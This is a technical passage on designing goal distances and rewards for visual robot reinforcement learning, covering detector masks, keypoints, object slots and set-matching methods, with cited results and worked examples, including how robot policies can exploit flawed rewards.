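The reward makes this behaviour profitable. In the simulated experiments, the agent lost 1 point per step, gained the mask reward, and received 5 points on arrival. Suppose the real robot used the same values. An honest reach that takes 30 steps with an average mask reward of 0.2 totals −24 + 5 = −19. An agent that finds a view in which a false box fills half the image loses only about 0.013 per step, or 1.3 points over a full episode. It scores far better by never arriving. (The paper does not report how large the false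 boxes were.)

Grounding DINO worked much better when it was used only after training. The team trained another policy in simulation with ground-truth masks, then ran it on a real UR10e arm with Grounding DINO supplying the bounding boxes. The hand came within 15 cm of the target in 96% of trials with familiar objects and 92% with new ones. A detection error during deployment can make an attempt fail, but the policy has not learned to exploit such errors.

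False boxes can harm training even when they do not affect the reward. In *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025) used masks only to show a simulated robot its target and computed the reward from true distance. A grasp counted as successful if at least one side of the gripper touched the object. Policies trained on Grounding DINO's masks succeeded in 21% of trials, compared with 90% for policies trained on true masks and tested with Grounding DINO. With new objects, the policies trained on true masks succeeded in 82% of trials when the target was alone on the table, but only 67% when two other objects were present, because the detector had more things to confuse with the target.

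Missed detections seem to do less damage than false ones. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) tested this with agents that follow written instructions in games. Deleting some of the true rewards from a perfect reward hurt learning less than adding small false ones in the wrong places. In a mask-based reward, a false box draws the agent toward the wrong place, while a missed object only withholds the reward for a moment.

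Designers can filter out some false detections if they know the setting. In *Continuously Improving Mobile Manipulation with Autonomous Real-World RL*, Mendonca, Panov and colleagues (2024) trained Spot robots in a fenced pen to move chairs, stand up a dustpan and sweep a paper bag, with rewards computed from detected objects. The detectors often picked up objects outside the pen, such as chairs, so the team rejected any detection there. They also gave Grounding DINO the names of many other everyday objects so that it would not have to label everything as the target. The finished policies succeeded in about 80% of trials on average. These filters would not catch an object inside the pen that looked like a chair and was mistaken for one.

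### What a mask leaves out

A black-and-white mask shows where the object is and how much of the image it covers, but not which part to grasp. Shahriar and colleagues give the example of a cup that the robot should hold by its handle, when a box-shaped mask only leads the hand to the middle. In their tests, masks that followed the object's outline worked slightly worse than boxes, possibly because they varied more from one object to another.

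A mask of just the handle would help if a segmentation network could find the handle reliably. *Flow as Flow* (2026) describes a similar problem with robot parts. SAM3, a general segmentation model, marked the visible arm when prompted for the "end-effector", meaning the robot's hand. A model specialised in robot parts marked the whole robot, and it found the hand only after the researchers fine-tuned it on 300 images they had labelled themselves.

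Masking also handles orientation poorly. A box around a mug can look the same whether the handle points left or right. ROLL keeps the object's own pixels, so its latent could in principle encode which way the mug faces, but its reward may barely penalize a wrong angle. Masks also cannot reveal what the camera cannot see, such as whether a closed box is full. And when the hand's final position is part of the task, as in the cube-stacking test where the hand had to end within 2 cm of its goal, a distance computed with the robot masked out cannot be used to determine whether the task succeeded.

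Such properties have to come from other measurements. To reward a Spot robot for moving a chair, Mendonca and colleagues combined the chair's mask with readings from a depth camera to estimate its position and the direction it faced. The reward was

r = −x + e^(−x) + e^(−10x) + e^(−w) + e^(−10w),

where x is the chair's distance from its goal position and w is the difference in angle. The formula fixes how much a turned chair costs compared with a displaced one, and the designers wrote it by hand.

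## Keypoints as coordinates for the goal

A mask shows which pixels belong to an object, but it often leaves the object's orientation unclear. A keypoint is a single tracked point, such as the corner of a block or the head of a hammer, described by its coordinates in the image or in space. Several keypoints on one object record both where the object is and which way it faces. If the current view puts the points at p₁ to p_K and the goal image puts the same points at g₁ to g_K, the simplest goal distance is

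d = Σ ‖p_i − g_i‖, summed over the K points.

With keypoints, the latent is a short list of coordinates in pixels or centimetres, so a designer can work out how much each error adds to the distance.

### From heat maps to coordinates

A keypoint network first produces a heat map for each point. This is a grid of scores a(i, j), which are high where the network detects the feature that the point should follow. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

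s(i, j) = exp(a(i, j)/α) / Σ exp(a(i′, j′)/α).

A small α concentrates the probability on the highest scores. The point's coordinates are then its expected position, the average of all grid positions weighted by these probabilities:

f = (Σ i · s(i, j), Σ j · s(i, j)).

The average position changes smoothly with the scores, so training can adjust the network through it. Picking the highest-scoring cell would give similar coordinates, but they would jump from cell to cell, and training could not adjust the network through them. The average fails when two places score equally well. If identical blocks sit at columns 20 and 60, the average position is column 40, where there is only table.

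*End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015) used this calculation inside a network that controlled a robot's motors directly. In *Deep Spatial Autoencoders for Visuomotor Learning*, Finn, Tan and colleagues (2015) then trained the points without labels, by reconstruction. Their encoder reduces a camera image to the coordinates of 16 points, and a decoder redraws a small greyscale copy of the image from those 32 numbers. The decoder can store the unchanging background in its weights, but it can draw a moving object in the right place only if some point follows that object. An extra penalty discourages sudden changes in the points' velocity.

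The team tested this on a PR2 robot. A controller without vision first attempted each task about 50 times to collect images for the encoder. A person then supplied a goal image and a target position for the hand, and the robot learned a new controller whose cost included the distance between the current and goal keypoints. The new controller slid a toy block 30 cm and left it 0.9 cm from the goal on average, compared with 4.6 cm for the controller without vision. It also scooped a bag of rice into a bowl with a spatula in 9 of 10 trials and hung a loop of rope on a hook in 60 of 70. The controller without vision succeeded in none of the rice trials and 7 of the rope trials.

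A more conventional autoencoder reconstructed the images more accurately, but the controller trained on its latents became unstable and left the block 24 cm from the goal. Some of the keypoints were also useless because they encoded changes in lighting or camera exposure. Finn and colleagues therefore recorded fifty images of the goal scene and dropped every keypoint whose heat map was not sharply peaked in all of them. Without this step, the block controller also became unstable, with an error of 30 cm, the full length of the push.

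### Moving features between frames

Kulkarni, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control*, trained keypoints from motion more directly. Their network, Transporter, takes a source frame x_s and a target frame x_t from the same video, up to 20 steps apart. It computes a grid of features Φ and a set of keypoints for each frame, and then builds a mixed grid:

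Φ̂ = (1 − H_s) · (1 − H_t) · Φ(x_s) + H_t · Φ(x_t).

H_s and H_t are 1 near the keypoints of the source and target frames and fall to 0 elsewhere. The formula erases the source features around both sets of keypoints and pastes in the target's features around the target's keypoints. Another network is trained to reconstruct the target frame from the result. If a ball has moved and no keypoint is on it, its features stay in the old place and the reconstruction is wrong, so training places keypoints on whatever moves.

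The team tracked objects for up to 200 frames in three Atari games and a simulated scene with four blocks. Transporter was more accurate than two earlier methods in all of them except *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the results were similar. But the test was lenient, since it counted a track as correct if its average error was within the average size of an object, or about 7.5% of the image width in the block scene. A goal distance for placing a block must be much more precise.

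Kulkarni and colleagues also gave the keypoints, with the image features found at them, to an agent that played five Atari games. After 100,000 interactions, the agent outscored SimPLe, which learns a model of the game, in four of the five. It averaged 19.3 points against SimPLe's 12.7 in *Breakout*, but 237 against 371 in *Seaquest*. The reward came from the game score, so these results support using keypoints as input to a policy, but the experiment did not test them as a measure of distance to a goal.

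### Each point counts once

Keypoints keep a large object from counting more than a small one, as it does in a whole-image distance. In the earlier example, a misplaced hand changed 40 patches and a misplaced block changed 4. With one keypoint on the hand and one on the block, a 5 cm error in either adds 5 cm to the distance. Unlike pixel error, the keypoint distance also keeps growing as the block moves farther from its goal position.

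But the network may put most of its points on the arm. Training on motion encourages this, because the arm moves in nearly every frame and the object moves only when something touches it. Given video of a Sawyer arm above some toys, Transporter placed keypoints on the robot's joints as well as on the toys. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual 3D Keypoints for Control* (2021) shows the same pattern in a hammering task, where one point followed the hammer's handle and the others followed joints of the arm. The arm can then still count for more than the object in the distance, now because it has more points. With four points on the arm and one on the block, for example, a wrong pose that moves each arm point by 5 cm adds 20 cm to the distance, while leaving the block 5 cm off target adds only 5 cm.

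This matters for any reward built directly on such points, as in *Learning by Watching* (2021), which used Transporter keypoints that covered both the arm's pose and the object's location. One remedy is to penalise keypoints that fall on the background during training, as *End-to-end Reinforcement Learning of Robotic Manipulation with Robust Keypoints Representation* (2022) does with masks from the simulator.

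In *Keypoints into the Future*, Manuelli, Li and colleagues (2020) instead chose points from inside a mask of the object. They used a network that gives each pixel a descriptor, a list of numbers meant to stay the same when the same physical point appears in another view. The system samples 100 points on the object and keeps four or five well-spaced ones that it can find reliably. It then learns how actions move those points and plans towards their goal positions. Both remedies, like masking the image, need someone to specify which object matters.

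### A block turned by 90 degrees

The spread of the points determines whether the distance can detect rotation. Take a square block with sides of 6 cm, in the right place but turned by 90 degrees. A single keypoint at its centre has not moved, so the distance is 0. With a keypoint on each corner, every corner now sits where its neighbour should be, 6 cm away, and the four errors add up to 24 cm. In general, turning an object by an angle θ moves a point at radius r from the axis by

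2r · sin(θ/2).

Each corner is 4.24 cm from the centre, so a quarter turn leaves it 6 cm from where it started. Sliding the block 6 cm without turning it gives the same distance. Placing the points twice as far from the centre would double the distance for the quarter turn but not for the slide. The placement of the points therefore determines how much rotation counts relative to position.

Manuelli and colleagues' results suggest that a few well-spread keypoints are enough for many purposes. In their simulated tasks with an overhead camera, the object had to move 11 cm and turn 32 degrees on average. The planner finished within 1.2 cm and 3.9 degrees of the goal, about the same as with ground-truth 3D positions. With mugs of various shapes, the position error stayed at 1.2 cm, but the angle error rose to 15 degrees.

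### Sum, mean or maximum

A designer also has to combine the errors of several points into one number. The table compares four ways of doing this for a long tool with two keypoints at each end. The bounded reward comes from Allshire, Mittal and colleagues (2021), in *Transferring Dexterous Manipulation from GPU Simulation to a Remote Real-World TriFinger*, who give each point a reward of

K(x) = 1 / (e^(30x) + 2 + e^(−30x)),

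where x is its error in metres, and add up the results. A point in the right place earns 0.25, and a point 20 cm away earns almost nothing.

| Invented outcome | Errors (cm) | Sum | Mean | Maximum | Bounded reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool swung out about one end | 0, 0, 8, 8 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 0.65 |
| Whole tool shifted | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 0.60 |
| Tool in place, one point tracked wrongly | 0, 0, 0, 30 | 30 | 7.5 | 30 | 0.75 |

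If the number of points is fixed, the sum and the mean rank outcomes in the same order. Here they rank the tool with one end in place first, while the maximum ranks the shifted tool first because no part of it is far off. The maximum is the strictest choice, since it is small only when every point is close. It also keeps an object from counting more because it has more points. But a single tracking mistake can determine the whole distance. The bounded reward limits the effect of such a mistake and correctly ranks the tool that is really in place highest, but it gives little guidance when the object is far from its goal.

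The choice also affects success criteria. *S3K* (2020) treats a plug as inserted when three keypoint errors add up to less than 2.5 cm, so no single point can be off by more than that. *A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation* (Patel, Yin and colleagues, 2025) requires an average error within 5 cm, so accurate points can offset an inaccurate one.

Allshire and colleagues used the eight corners of a box around the object as keypoints. A three-fingered robot had to pick up a cube and hold it at a chosen position and angle. After training only in simulation, it succeeded in 83% of trials on the real robot. In simulation, keypoints worked substantially better than describing the cube by a position and a separate rotation.

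### SimToolReal

Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026), in *SimToolReal*, used the maximum. They trained one policy in simulation to grasp tool-like shapes, each made of a handle and a head, and move them to random poses. The goal distance is

d = max ‖o_i − g_i‖, taken over four keypoints,

where o_i and g_i are the current and goal positions of point i. The keypoints are corners of an imaginary box, 14 cm long and 3 cm wide and high, that is the same size for every tool. No keypoint network is involved, because the system calculates the points from an estimate of the tool's position and orientation.

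The long box makes the distance more sensitive to where the tool points than to its roll about its own length. By the formula above, a quarter turn end over end moves each point 10.1 cm, while a quarter roll moves it only 3 cm. The researchers wanted this bias because tool use usually depends on aligning the long axis. Their tests counted a pose as reached when d was below 2 cm, so a tool in exactly the right position could pass with a roll error of about 56 degrees, but only 16 degrees of error about either of the other two axes. The larger roll error doesn't matter for a round marker, but it might for a spatula.

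The agent earns a reward only when d falls below its smallest value so far for that goal, with a bonus for reaching the goal, so it gains nothing by hovering nearby. As with masks, the object's keypoints give no guidance before the hand touches the object, and separate rewards cover approaching and lifting it.

On the real robot, the policy followed a series of goal poses taken from a video of a person using the tool. In 120 trials with 12 tools new to the policy, it reached an average of 79% of the goal poses across all tasks, ranging from 58% for screwdrivers to 100% for whiteboard erasers. In simulation, it matched policies trained on a single tool and a single path. The real-robot score uses the same kind of keypoint distance and the same pose tracker as the controller, so it does not measure success independently. Kedia and colleagues note that following the poses does not guarantee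 that the tool has done its job, especially when the job needs force.

### Rewards for following a path

Some tasks need more than a final position. A goal image cannot tell a robot to swing a hammer three times, because the hammer may end where it began. de Bakker, Hejna and colleagues (2025), in *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models*, give each keypoint a planned path instead. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, marks the keypoints and writes about 20 positions for each of them and for the robot's wrist. A policy then learns in simulation to follow the paths under the reward

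r = exp(−β · mean error) + exp(−1/(N + ε)).

The mean error is the average distance between the keypoints and their planned positions at that moment, and β sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. N is the number of fingertips in contact with something, and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. Four touching fingertips earn about 0.78, nearly as much as perfect tracking, so a hand could earn a high reward by holding on without moving. But an episode ends early if the mean error passes a limit, which starts at 3 to 20 cm depending on the task and halves during training.

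When the model was given a few successful examples, the system came close to the success rates of handwritten plans in eight simulated tasks, including opening a fridge and closing scissors. On a real robot, with 20 trials per task, it placed a bottle on a plate in 90% of trials, slid a box to a bottle in 85% and hammered three times in 65%. The policy failed to follow the whole path in 26% of simulated trials, though some of those still succeeded. In 3%, it followed the path but the task still failed.

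The bottle task shows the problem with using only one keypoint. When the keypoint was on the upper half of the bottle, the policy often laid the bottle on its side, which brought the point closer to the plate. If the point is 15 cm up a bottle 6 cm wide, it ends 15 cm above the plate when the bottle stands and about 3 cm when it lies down. The success test required only that the robot lift the bottle and that the bottle touch the top of the plate, so a bottle on its side could pass. A second keypoint near the base, with its own path, would have distinguished a standing bottle from one on its side.

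### Lost and mislabelled points

A keypoint distance is accurate only if the tracking is. In *SimToolReal*, losing track of the tool's pose caused 43.7% of failures, more than dropping the tool (34.5%). De Bakker and colleagues also found that tracking errors were the most common cause of failure on their real robot. The hand often causes these errors by covering the object it is holding. Finn and colleagues handled brief gaps with a filter that predicts a hidden point's position from its earlier motion. In *S3K*, the tip of a plug stays hidden once it enters the socket, so the researchers tracked the socket's opening instead. This worked because they knew in advance where the tip would go.

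Symmetry causes a different problem. A plain square block looks the same after a quarter turn, so a tracker may swap the labels of its corners, making the distance jump between 0 and 6 cm per corner while the block stays still. If the task doesn't depend on which side faces forward, even a correctly tracked quarter turn produces a false 6 cm error. Taking the smallest distance over the four equivalent labellings would remove this error, but the designer must first recognise the symmetry. Kedia and colleagues used a more practical solution for one of their screwdrivers, sticking coloured tape on its handle.

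Keypoints learned from video can also track the wrong things. Transporter cannot handle a moving background because its training treats all motion alike. It may also lack keypoints for objects absent from its training data, so Kulkarni and colleagues say some Atari games would require continued training of the keypoint model during play.

### Ropes, ink and closed boxes

Keypoints suit deformable objects better than a single pose, but a keypoint goal constrains only the points it specifies. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning for Keypoint Positioning*, Rodrigues, Zeynalpour and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to drag a rope by one end until the free end came within 3 cm of a target. The camera system finds the rope's outline and spaces five points along it. The policy succeeded in 96.4% of simulated trials with noise and varied physics, and in 9 of 10 trials on a real robot.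 When the held end also had a target, it succeeded in 88.8% of simulated trials and 8 of 10 real ones. In both tasks, the rest of the rope could take any shape.

The held end moves with the gripper, so it is as easy to place as a point on the arm. The reward counts the held end's error only while the free end is within 3 cm of its target, which stops the agent from placing only the held end. Placing the free end first still caused trouble in both real failures with two targets, where the free end reached its target and then left it before the held end was in place.

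A keypoint on a drawer handle shows whether the drawer is open, and two on the handles of a pair of scissors show whether the blades are closed. Four points calculated from a single rigid pose, as in *SimToolReal*, cannot describe scissors. Other outcomes do not move any keypoint. The erasers in that study reached every goal pose, but their keypoints would have been in the same places if the ink had stayed on the board. Keypoints, like masks, also cannot show whether a closed box is full.

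## Object slots and how two sets of slots are compared

Masks and keypoints usually require someone to choose the object in advance. An encoder with slots divides the whole scene into a fixed number of vectors, ideally one per object, and can learn to do this from unlabelled images. A goal distance can then compare the red block in the current view with the red block in the goal image, even if the robot's arm fills most of the picture. But the encoder may put the same object in different slots for different images, so the system must match the slots before it can measure how far each object is from its goal.

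### How slots compete for an image

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method behind many of these encoders. A network first turns the image into feature vectors x_1 to x_N, each describing a small region. The slots, s_1 to s_K, start as random draws from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and spread the encoder learns in training. In each round, the encoder scores how well every feature fits every slot:

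M(i, j) = k(x_i) · q(s_j) / √D.

Here k and q are learned linear maps that turn features and slots into vectors of the same length, D. Slot attention applies a softmax across the slots, whereas keypoint networks apply it across the cells of a heat map. The softmax turns each feature's scores into shares that add up to 1, so one slot can get a larger share of a feature only if the other slots get less. With two slots, a feature that scores 2 with the first and 0 with the second goes 88% to the first and 12% to the second.

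Each slot then averages the features, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot. The updated slots compete for the same features again in the next round. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, in which each cluster centre repeatedly moves to the average of the points assigned to it. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training. After the first round a slot could still cover parts of several objects, but by the second the slots had begun to specialise.

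Training the slots to reconstruct the image pushes them towards representing objects, whereas clustering alone might just as well produce shadows or patches of colour. A decoder renders each slot separately as a picture with a mask, then blends these pictures into a copy of the whole image. Each slot holds few numbers, which favours putting one object in each slot, because one coherent object takes fewer numbers to describe than halves of two different ones.

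On rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, the masks matched the true objects almost perfectly, scoring 98.8% on a scale where random grouping scores 0. Colour seems to help a good deal with flat shapes, since the method scored 91.3% on coloured shapes and 69.4% on white ones. In one of five training runs on Tetris-like pieces, the slots divided the image into stripes.

The designer also has to choose the number of slots, which *MetaSlot* (2025) treats as a limitation of the method. In Locatello and colleagues' tests, spare slots held only background, and the plain background usually spread over all the slots. This did not harm reconstruction, but an "empty" slot is still a vector, so it still gets compared with something when a distance is computed.

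### Separate numbers for position and appearance

Slot attention mixes an object's position, colour and shape into one vector. Two other encoders used for control keep them apart.

*SCALOR* (Jiang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2019) describes each object in a video by its presence, centre position, size and depth relative to other objects, plus a separate vector for its appearance. SCALOR lays a grid over the image and proposes one object per cell. A small recurrent network then tracks each detected object by searching each new frame around the object's last position. To avoid finding the same object again, SCALOR rejects any new proposal that overlaps too much with an object it already tracks.

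Deep latent particles are closer to keypoints. Daniel and Tamar (2022), in *Unsupervised Image Representation Learning with Deep Latent Particles*, represent an image as a set of points, each with coordinates and a short description of the surrounding region. They propose positions with the same softmax average that keypoint networks use, and train the encoder by reconstruction. A later version adds each region's size, depth and transparency. Designers usually allow more particles than there are objects, and the encoder makes the spare ones nearly transparent, so a system can tell which to ignore.

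### Three ways to compare two sets

The same correspondence problem arises whether the distance serves as a reward or, as in *Slot-MPC* (2026), as a planner's cost. We write d(s, g) for the distance between a slot s of the current image and a slot g of the goal image.

The simplest method compares slots by fixed index:

Σ d(s_i, g_i).

This works for keypoints because a keypoint network always outputs them in the same order, for example with the hammer's head first. In slot attention, the order of the slots depends on the random starting values, so encoding the same picture twice can produce a large distance between the two encodings. Using the same starting values for both images removes the randomness, but a block may still end up in a different slot after it has moved.

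One-to-one matching pairs every current slot with a different goal slot and chooses the pairing π with the lowest total:

min Σ d(s_i, g_π(i)), taken over all pairings π.

Two sets of 24 slots can be paired in about 6 × 10²³ ways, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in a number of steps that grows only as the cube of the number of slots. *Multiset-Equivariant Set Prediction with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (2021) proves that if d is a proper distance, the total is zero only when the two sets are identical.

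The Chamfer distance lets each slot choose its nearest neighbour in the other set, even if another slot has already chosen it:

Σ min d(s_i, g_j) over j, plus Σ min d(s_i, g_j) over i.

The left-hand sum goes from state to goal and the right-hand sum from goal to state. Some versions use averages or squared distances instead. Computing the distance takes less computation than one-to-one matching, and the amount grows as the square of the number of slots.

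Suppose two identical blocks are stacked at position 0, seen from above, and the goal image shows one at 0 and one at 1. The state is {0, 0} and the goal is {0, 1}. Both current slots match the goal slot at 0, so the state-to-goal sum is 0, as if the task were done. One-to-one matching must pair one of the blocks with the goal slot at 1, so it gives a distance of 1. The goal-to-state sum is also 1, because the nearest block to the goal slot at 1 is at 0.

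| Invented case | State | Goal | Fixed index | One-to-one | Chamfer, state to goal | Chamfer, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene, slots in another order | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of two blocks in the wrong place | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One of three blocks in the wrong place | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Same scene, two slots on one block | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | undefined | needs a rule for the spare slot | 0 | 0 |

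Using both directions does not always help. In the case with three blocks, every slot has an exact match in the other set, although a block is in the wrong place. *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, in which the Chamfer distance between {1, 1, 2} and {1, 2, 2, 2} is 0.

This tolerance of duplicates is useful when the encoder creates them. If the encoder puts two slots on one block in the current image and one slot on it in the goal image, the Chamfer distance is still 0, which is correct. One-to-one matching leaves one slot unmatched. *Distances for Comparing Multisets and Sequences* (2022) describes adding a fixed penalty for each unmatched element, but here the penalty would make a finished task look unfinished. A designer therefore has to know whether duplicates usually come from the encoder or from the scene.

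### A red and a blue block change places

Matching also depends on how much each number in a slot counts. Suppose every slot holds a position and a colour, with 0 for red and k for blue. The red block is at 0 and the blue block at 1, while the goal image shows them the other way round. If the matching pairs the blocks by colour, each is one unit from its goal, and the squared distances add up to 2. If it pairs them by place, there is no position error, but each pair differs in colour by k, for a total of 2k². The best matching takes the cheaper option:

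cost = min(2k², 2).

With k = 0.1 the cost is 0.02, so the swap looks 99% solved before the robot has touched anything. The cost reflects the remaining work only when k is at least 1. Chamfer distances have the same weakness, because each slot's nearest neighbour also depends on k.

If the blocks are L units apart, the cost becomes min(2k², 2L²), so k must be at least the greatest distance between blocks for the matching to always pair them by colour. But a large k also makes the cost sensitive to small changes in colour. With k = 10, a shadow that shifts a block's colour a tenth of the way from red to blue adds 1 to the squared cost, as much as leaving the block one unit from its goal. In slot attention, no one chooses k, because training determines the scale of each number, as it did for the latents in RIG.

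A better solution is to use appearance only to pair the slots and position only to measure the distance. The swapped blocks then have a distance of 2 for any k above 0. This requires separate numbers for appearance and position, which SCALOR and deep latent particles provide. It doesn't help with two identical red blocks, because appearance can't determine how to pair them. Pairing them by position is more sensible.

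### One object at a time

*Self-Supervised Visual Reinforcement Learning with Object-Centric Representations* (Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius, 2020) applied this rule in an agent called SMORL. Like RIG, SMORL practises on goals it generates itself, but it uses SCALOR as its encoder and takes the slot of a single object as its goal. To make a goal, it picks an object that SCALOR found in an episode's first image, keeps the object's appearance and draws a new position from those in earlier data.

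To compute the reward, SMORL finds the current slot m whose appearance is closest to that of the goal slot g:

m = the slot k with the smallest ‖what_k − what_g‖.

It then measures only the position error of that slot:

r = −‖where_m − where_g‖, if ‖what_m − what_g‖ < α.

If no slot is within the threshold α, the agent receives a fixed negative reward. The threshold stops it from collecting reward for the wrong object when the right one is out of sight.

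At test time, SCALOR divides the goal image into slots. The agent works on one slot for a fixed number of steps, then moves on to the next object that is still out of place, cycling until everything is in place or time runs out. The arm's error can't outweigh a puck's because the two errors are never added together. However, SCALOR also gives the arm its own slot, so matching the arm's position can still be a separate goal.

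The researchers compared SMORL with RIG and Skew-Fit in simulated scenes with one and two pucks, measuring the pucks' real distance from their goals. SMORL did about as well as the better of the two older methods when the pucks started at fixed spots in front of the arm, and significantly better than both when they started at random positions. With two randomly placed pucks, RIG had made no progress after a million steps, while SMORL was still improving.

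In all the reported experiments with three and four pucks, the agents received the pucks' true positions. The researchers compared SMORL with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which received all the positions as one vector and had to move every puck to its goal at once. Soft actor-critic matched SMORL with two pucks but, even after more than 500 tuning runs, failed to rearrange any with three or four, while SMORL still could. Both agents had perfect positions, so SMORL's advantage came from its policy and its one-puck goals rather than from better perception.

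With one or two pucks, SMORL using images still performed significantly worse than soft actor-critic using the pucks' true positions. Zadaianchuk and colleagues suspect that hidden pucks, false detections and imperfect matching caused the gap.

### A reward over all the objects

Working on one object at a time assumes that placing one won't disturb another. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024), in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, tested that assumption with a simulated arm pushing cubes. Their agent, ECRL, receives all the particles from the current and goal images at once, and its policy can account for how the cubes affect each other. When three cubes had to end up next to each other and the agents were given true positions, ECRL succeeded in 96.3% of trials and SMORL in 71.6%, down from 93.2% for SMORL when the goals could be anywhere on the table.

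ECRL normally uses deep latent particles from two cameras. The team trained its policies in two ways, with a reward based on the cubes' true positions and with a "Chamfer reward" computed from the particles. The Chamfer reward matches particles by appearance and measures their distance by position, like SMORL's reward, but for all the cubes together. In the direction from state to goal, the distance is

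D(S→G) = (1/J) Σ (mean position error of the current particles matched to g_j).

J is the number of goal particles to which at least one current particle is matched, and the sum runs over those goal particles. The reward is −(D(S→G) + D(G→S)), averaged over the two cameras.

Averaging within each group keeps a block from counting more because it has more particles. Suppose the current image has three particles on a red block that is 5 cm off target and one on a blue block that is in place, while the goal image has one particle on each block. A plain average over the current particles gives 3.75 cm, while the grouped average gives 2.5 cm, the average error of the two blocks.

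Matching by appearance still includes the arm in the comparison, because it pairs the arm's particles in the current view with those in the goal image. Haramati and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to recognise particles on the cubes and dropped all others from the reward. ECRL discovers its particles without labels, but a person still has to decide which ones count towards the goal. Haramati and colleagues did this by labelling the particles in 20 images, which took five minutes. The policy still sees the arm, as in ROLL.

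A trial counted as a success when every cube was within slightly less than its own radius of its goal. Both rewards produced policies that worked from images, with these success rates:

| Cubes | ECRL, true-position reward | ECRL, Chamfer reward | SMORL, image reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.8% | 76.5% | 83.8% |
| 3 | 91.9% | 58.0% | 50.9% |

This comparison uses a new version of SMORL with the same particles and cameras as ECRL. SMORL's lead with two cubes makes sense, because a hidden cube disturbs its reward only when that cube is the current goal. ECRL's lead with three cubes is less certain, because the team trained each method only three times and ECRL's results varied by about 9 percentage points.

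The loss from using the Chamfer reward is much clearer. With three cubes, the average cube ended about twice as far from its goal as under the true-position reward. Haramati and colleagues attribute this to noisy particles and cubes that hide one another. But most of the drop in success from two cubes to three comes from having more cubes to place. With the Chamfer reward, each cube reached its goal 87.5% of the time in the two-cube task and 82.2% in the three-cube task. If the cubes failed independently, all of them would be in place 77% of the time with two cubes and 56% with three, close to the rates in the table.

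### More objects than in training

A policy that handles a set of slots can accept a larger set without changes to the network. Haramati and colleagues trained ECRL on three cubes and tested it on one to six. *Hierarchical Entity-centric Reinforcement Learning with Factored Subgoal Diffusion* (Haramati, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a harder task, in which the arm picks up cubes as well as pushing them. The system in that paper, HECRL, adds a network that proposes intermediate goals.

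| Cubes | ECRL, from images | HECRL, from images | HECRL, from true positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 77.0% | 94.0% |
| 3 (as in training) | 83.8% | 64.3% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 72.3% | 38.3% | 65.3% |
| 5 | 57.0% | 19.3% | 49.0% |
| 6 | 39.8% | 9.5% | 25.7% |

The decline looks steep because a trial counts as a success only if every cube is placed. With six cubes, ECRL placed all of them in 39.8% of trials but placed 82.6% of the individual cubes. Training on three cubes was important because agents trained on one or two got much worse as soon as the scene contained one more. With four cubes, HECRL scores 27 percentage points lower from images than from true positions, which shows how much of its decline comes from perception.

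In another demonstration, ECRL received a goal image with three cubes of different colours, while the table held twelve cubes, four of each colour. It gathered the cubes of each colour around the goal position for that colour. One-to-one matching could not express this task, because all four cubes of a colour share one goal. The researchers report no success rate for this demonstration.

These experiments test how the policy generalises, but they provide little evidence about the Chamfer reward because ECRL learned from true positions in all of them. HECRL dropped distance from its reward. The agent gets 0 at the goal and −1 everywhere else, and learns from recorded data which states lead to which goals.

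### Merged, split and missed objects

Every method of comparison assumes that the slots correspond to objects, but often they don't. When Haramati and colleagues replaced deep latent particles with slot attention, ECRL did equally well with one cube but solved almost no trials with two. The encoder often put both cubes in one slot, and the agent learned to push both to the midpoint between their goals. Haramati and colleagues had trained several slot attention models and used the one that separated objects best, but even that one didn't separate the cubes consistently.

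A goal distance would not reveal this mistake. If the slot records the cubes' average position, two cubes both at 5 give it the same value as cubes correctly placed at 0 and 10.

ECRL avoids merging by giving each of its 24 particles only four numbers for appearance, too few to describe two cubes. But several particles can then split a larger object between them. Given cubes stretched into cuboids, the encoder described them as several cubes side by side. Splitting can make the Chamfer distance positive even when an object is exactly in place. Suppose a bar has one particle at its centre in the goal image but two in the current image, each 3 cm from the centre. Each direction of the distance then adds 3 cm. *When Slots Compete* (2026) proposes merging slots while the encoder is training.

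Small objects are easy to miss because they take up little of the image, which is also why they contribute little to a whole-image distance. A block that covers 4 of 256 patches makes up 1.6% of the image, so leaving it out adds little to an encoder's reconstruction loss. *Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (2026), which applies slot attention to DINOv2 patches, reports that small cubes often merged into the robot or the background. Its remedy is to also train the slots with object masks, assigning a patch to an object that covers more than 15% of it. This again requires a person or another network to mark the objects.

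If the encoder misses a block in the goal image, SMORL never tries to move that block, and neither Hungarian matching nor a Chamfer distance can recover its target. If the encoder misses the block in the current image instead, there is no slot from which to measure the block's distance to its target.

Both SMORL and ECRL then apply a penalty. If the penalty is 0.5, an agent whose block is 0.8 from its goal would gain by hiding the block behind the arm. The penalty must therefore exceed the largest possible distance, but a penalty that large also punishes the agent when the arm briefly covers a block while pushing it properly. Haramati and colleagues added ECRL's penalty to stop the agent from hiding blocks or pushing them off the table.

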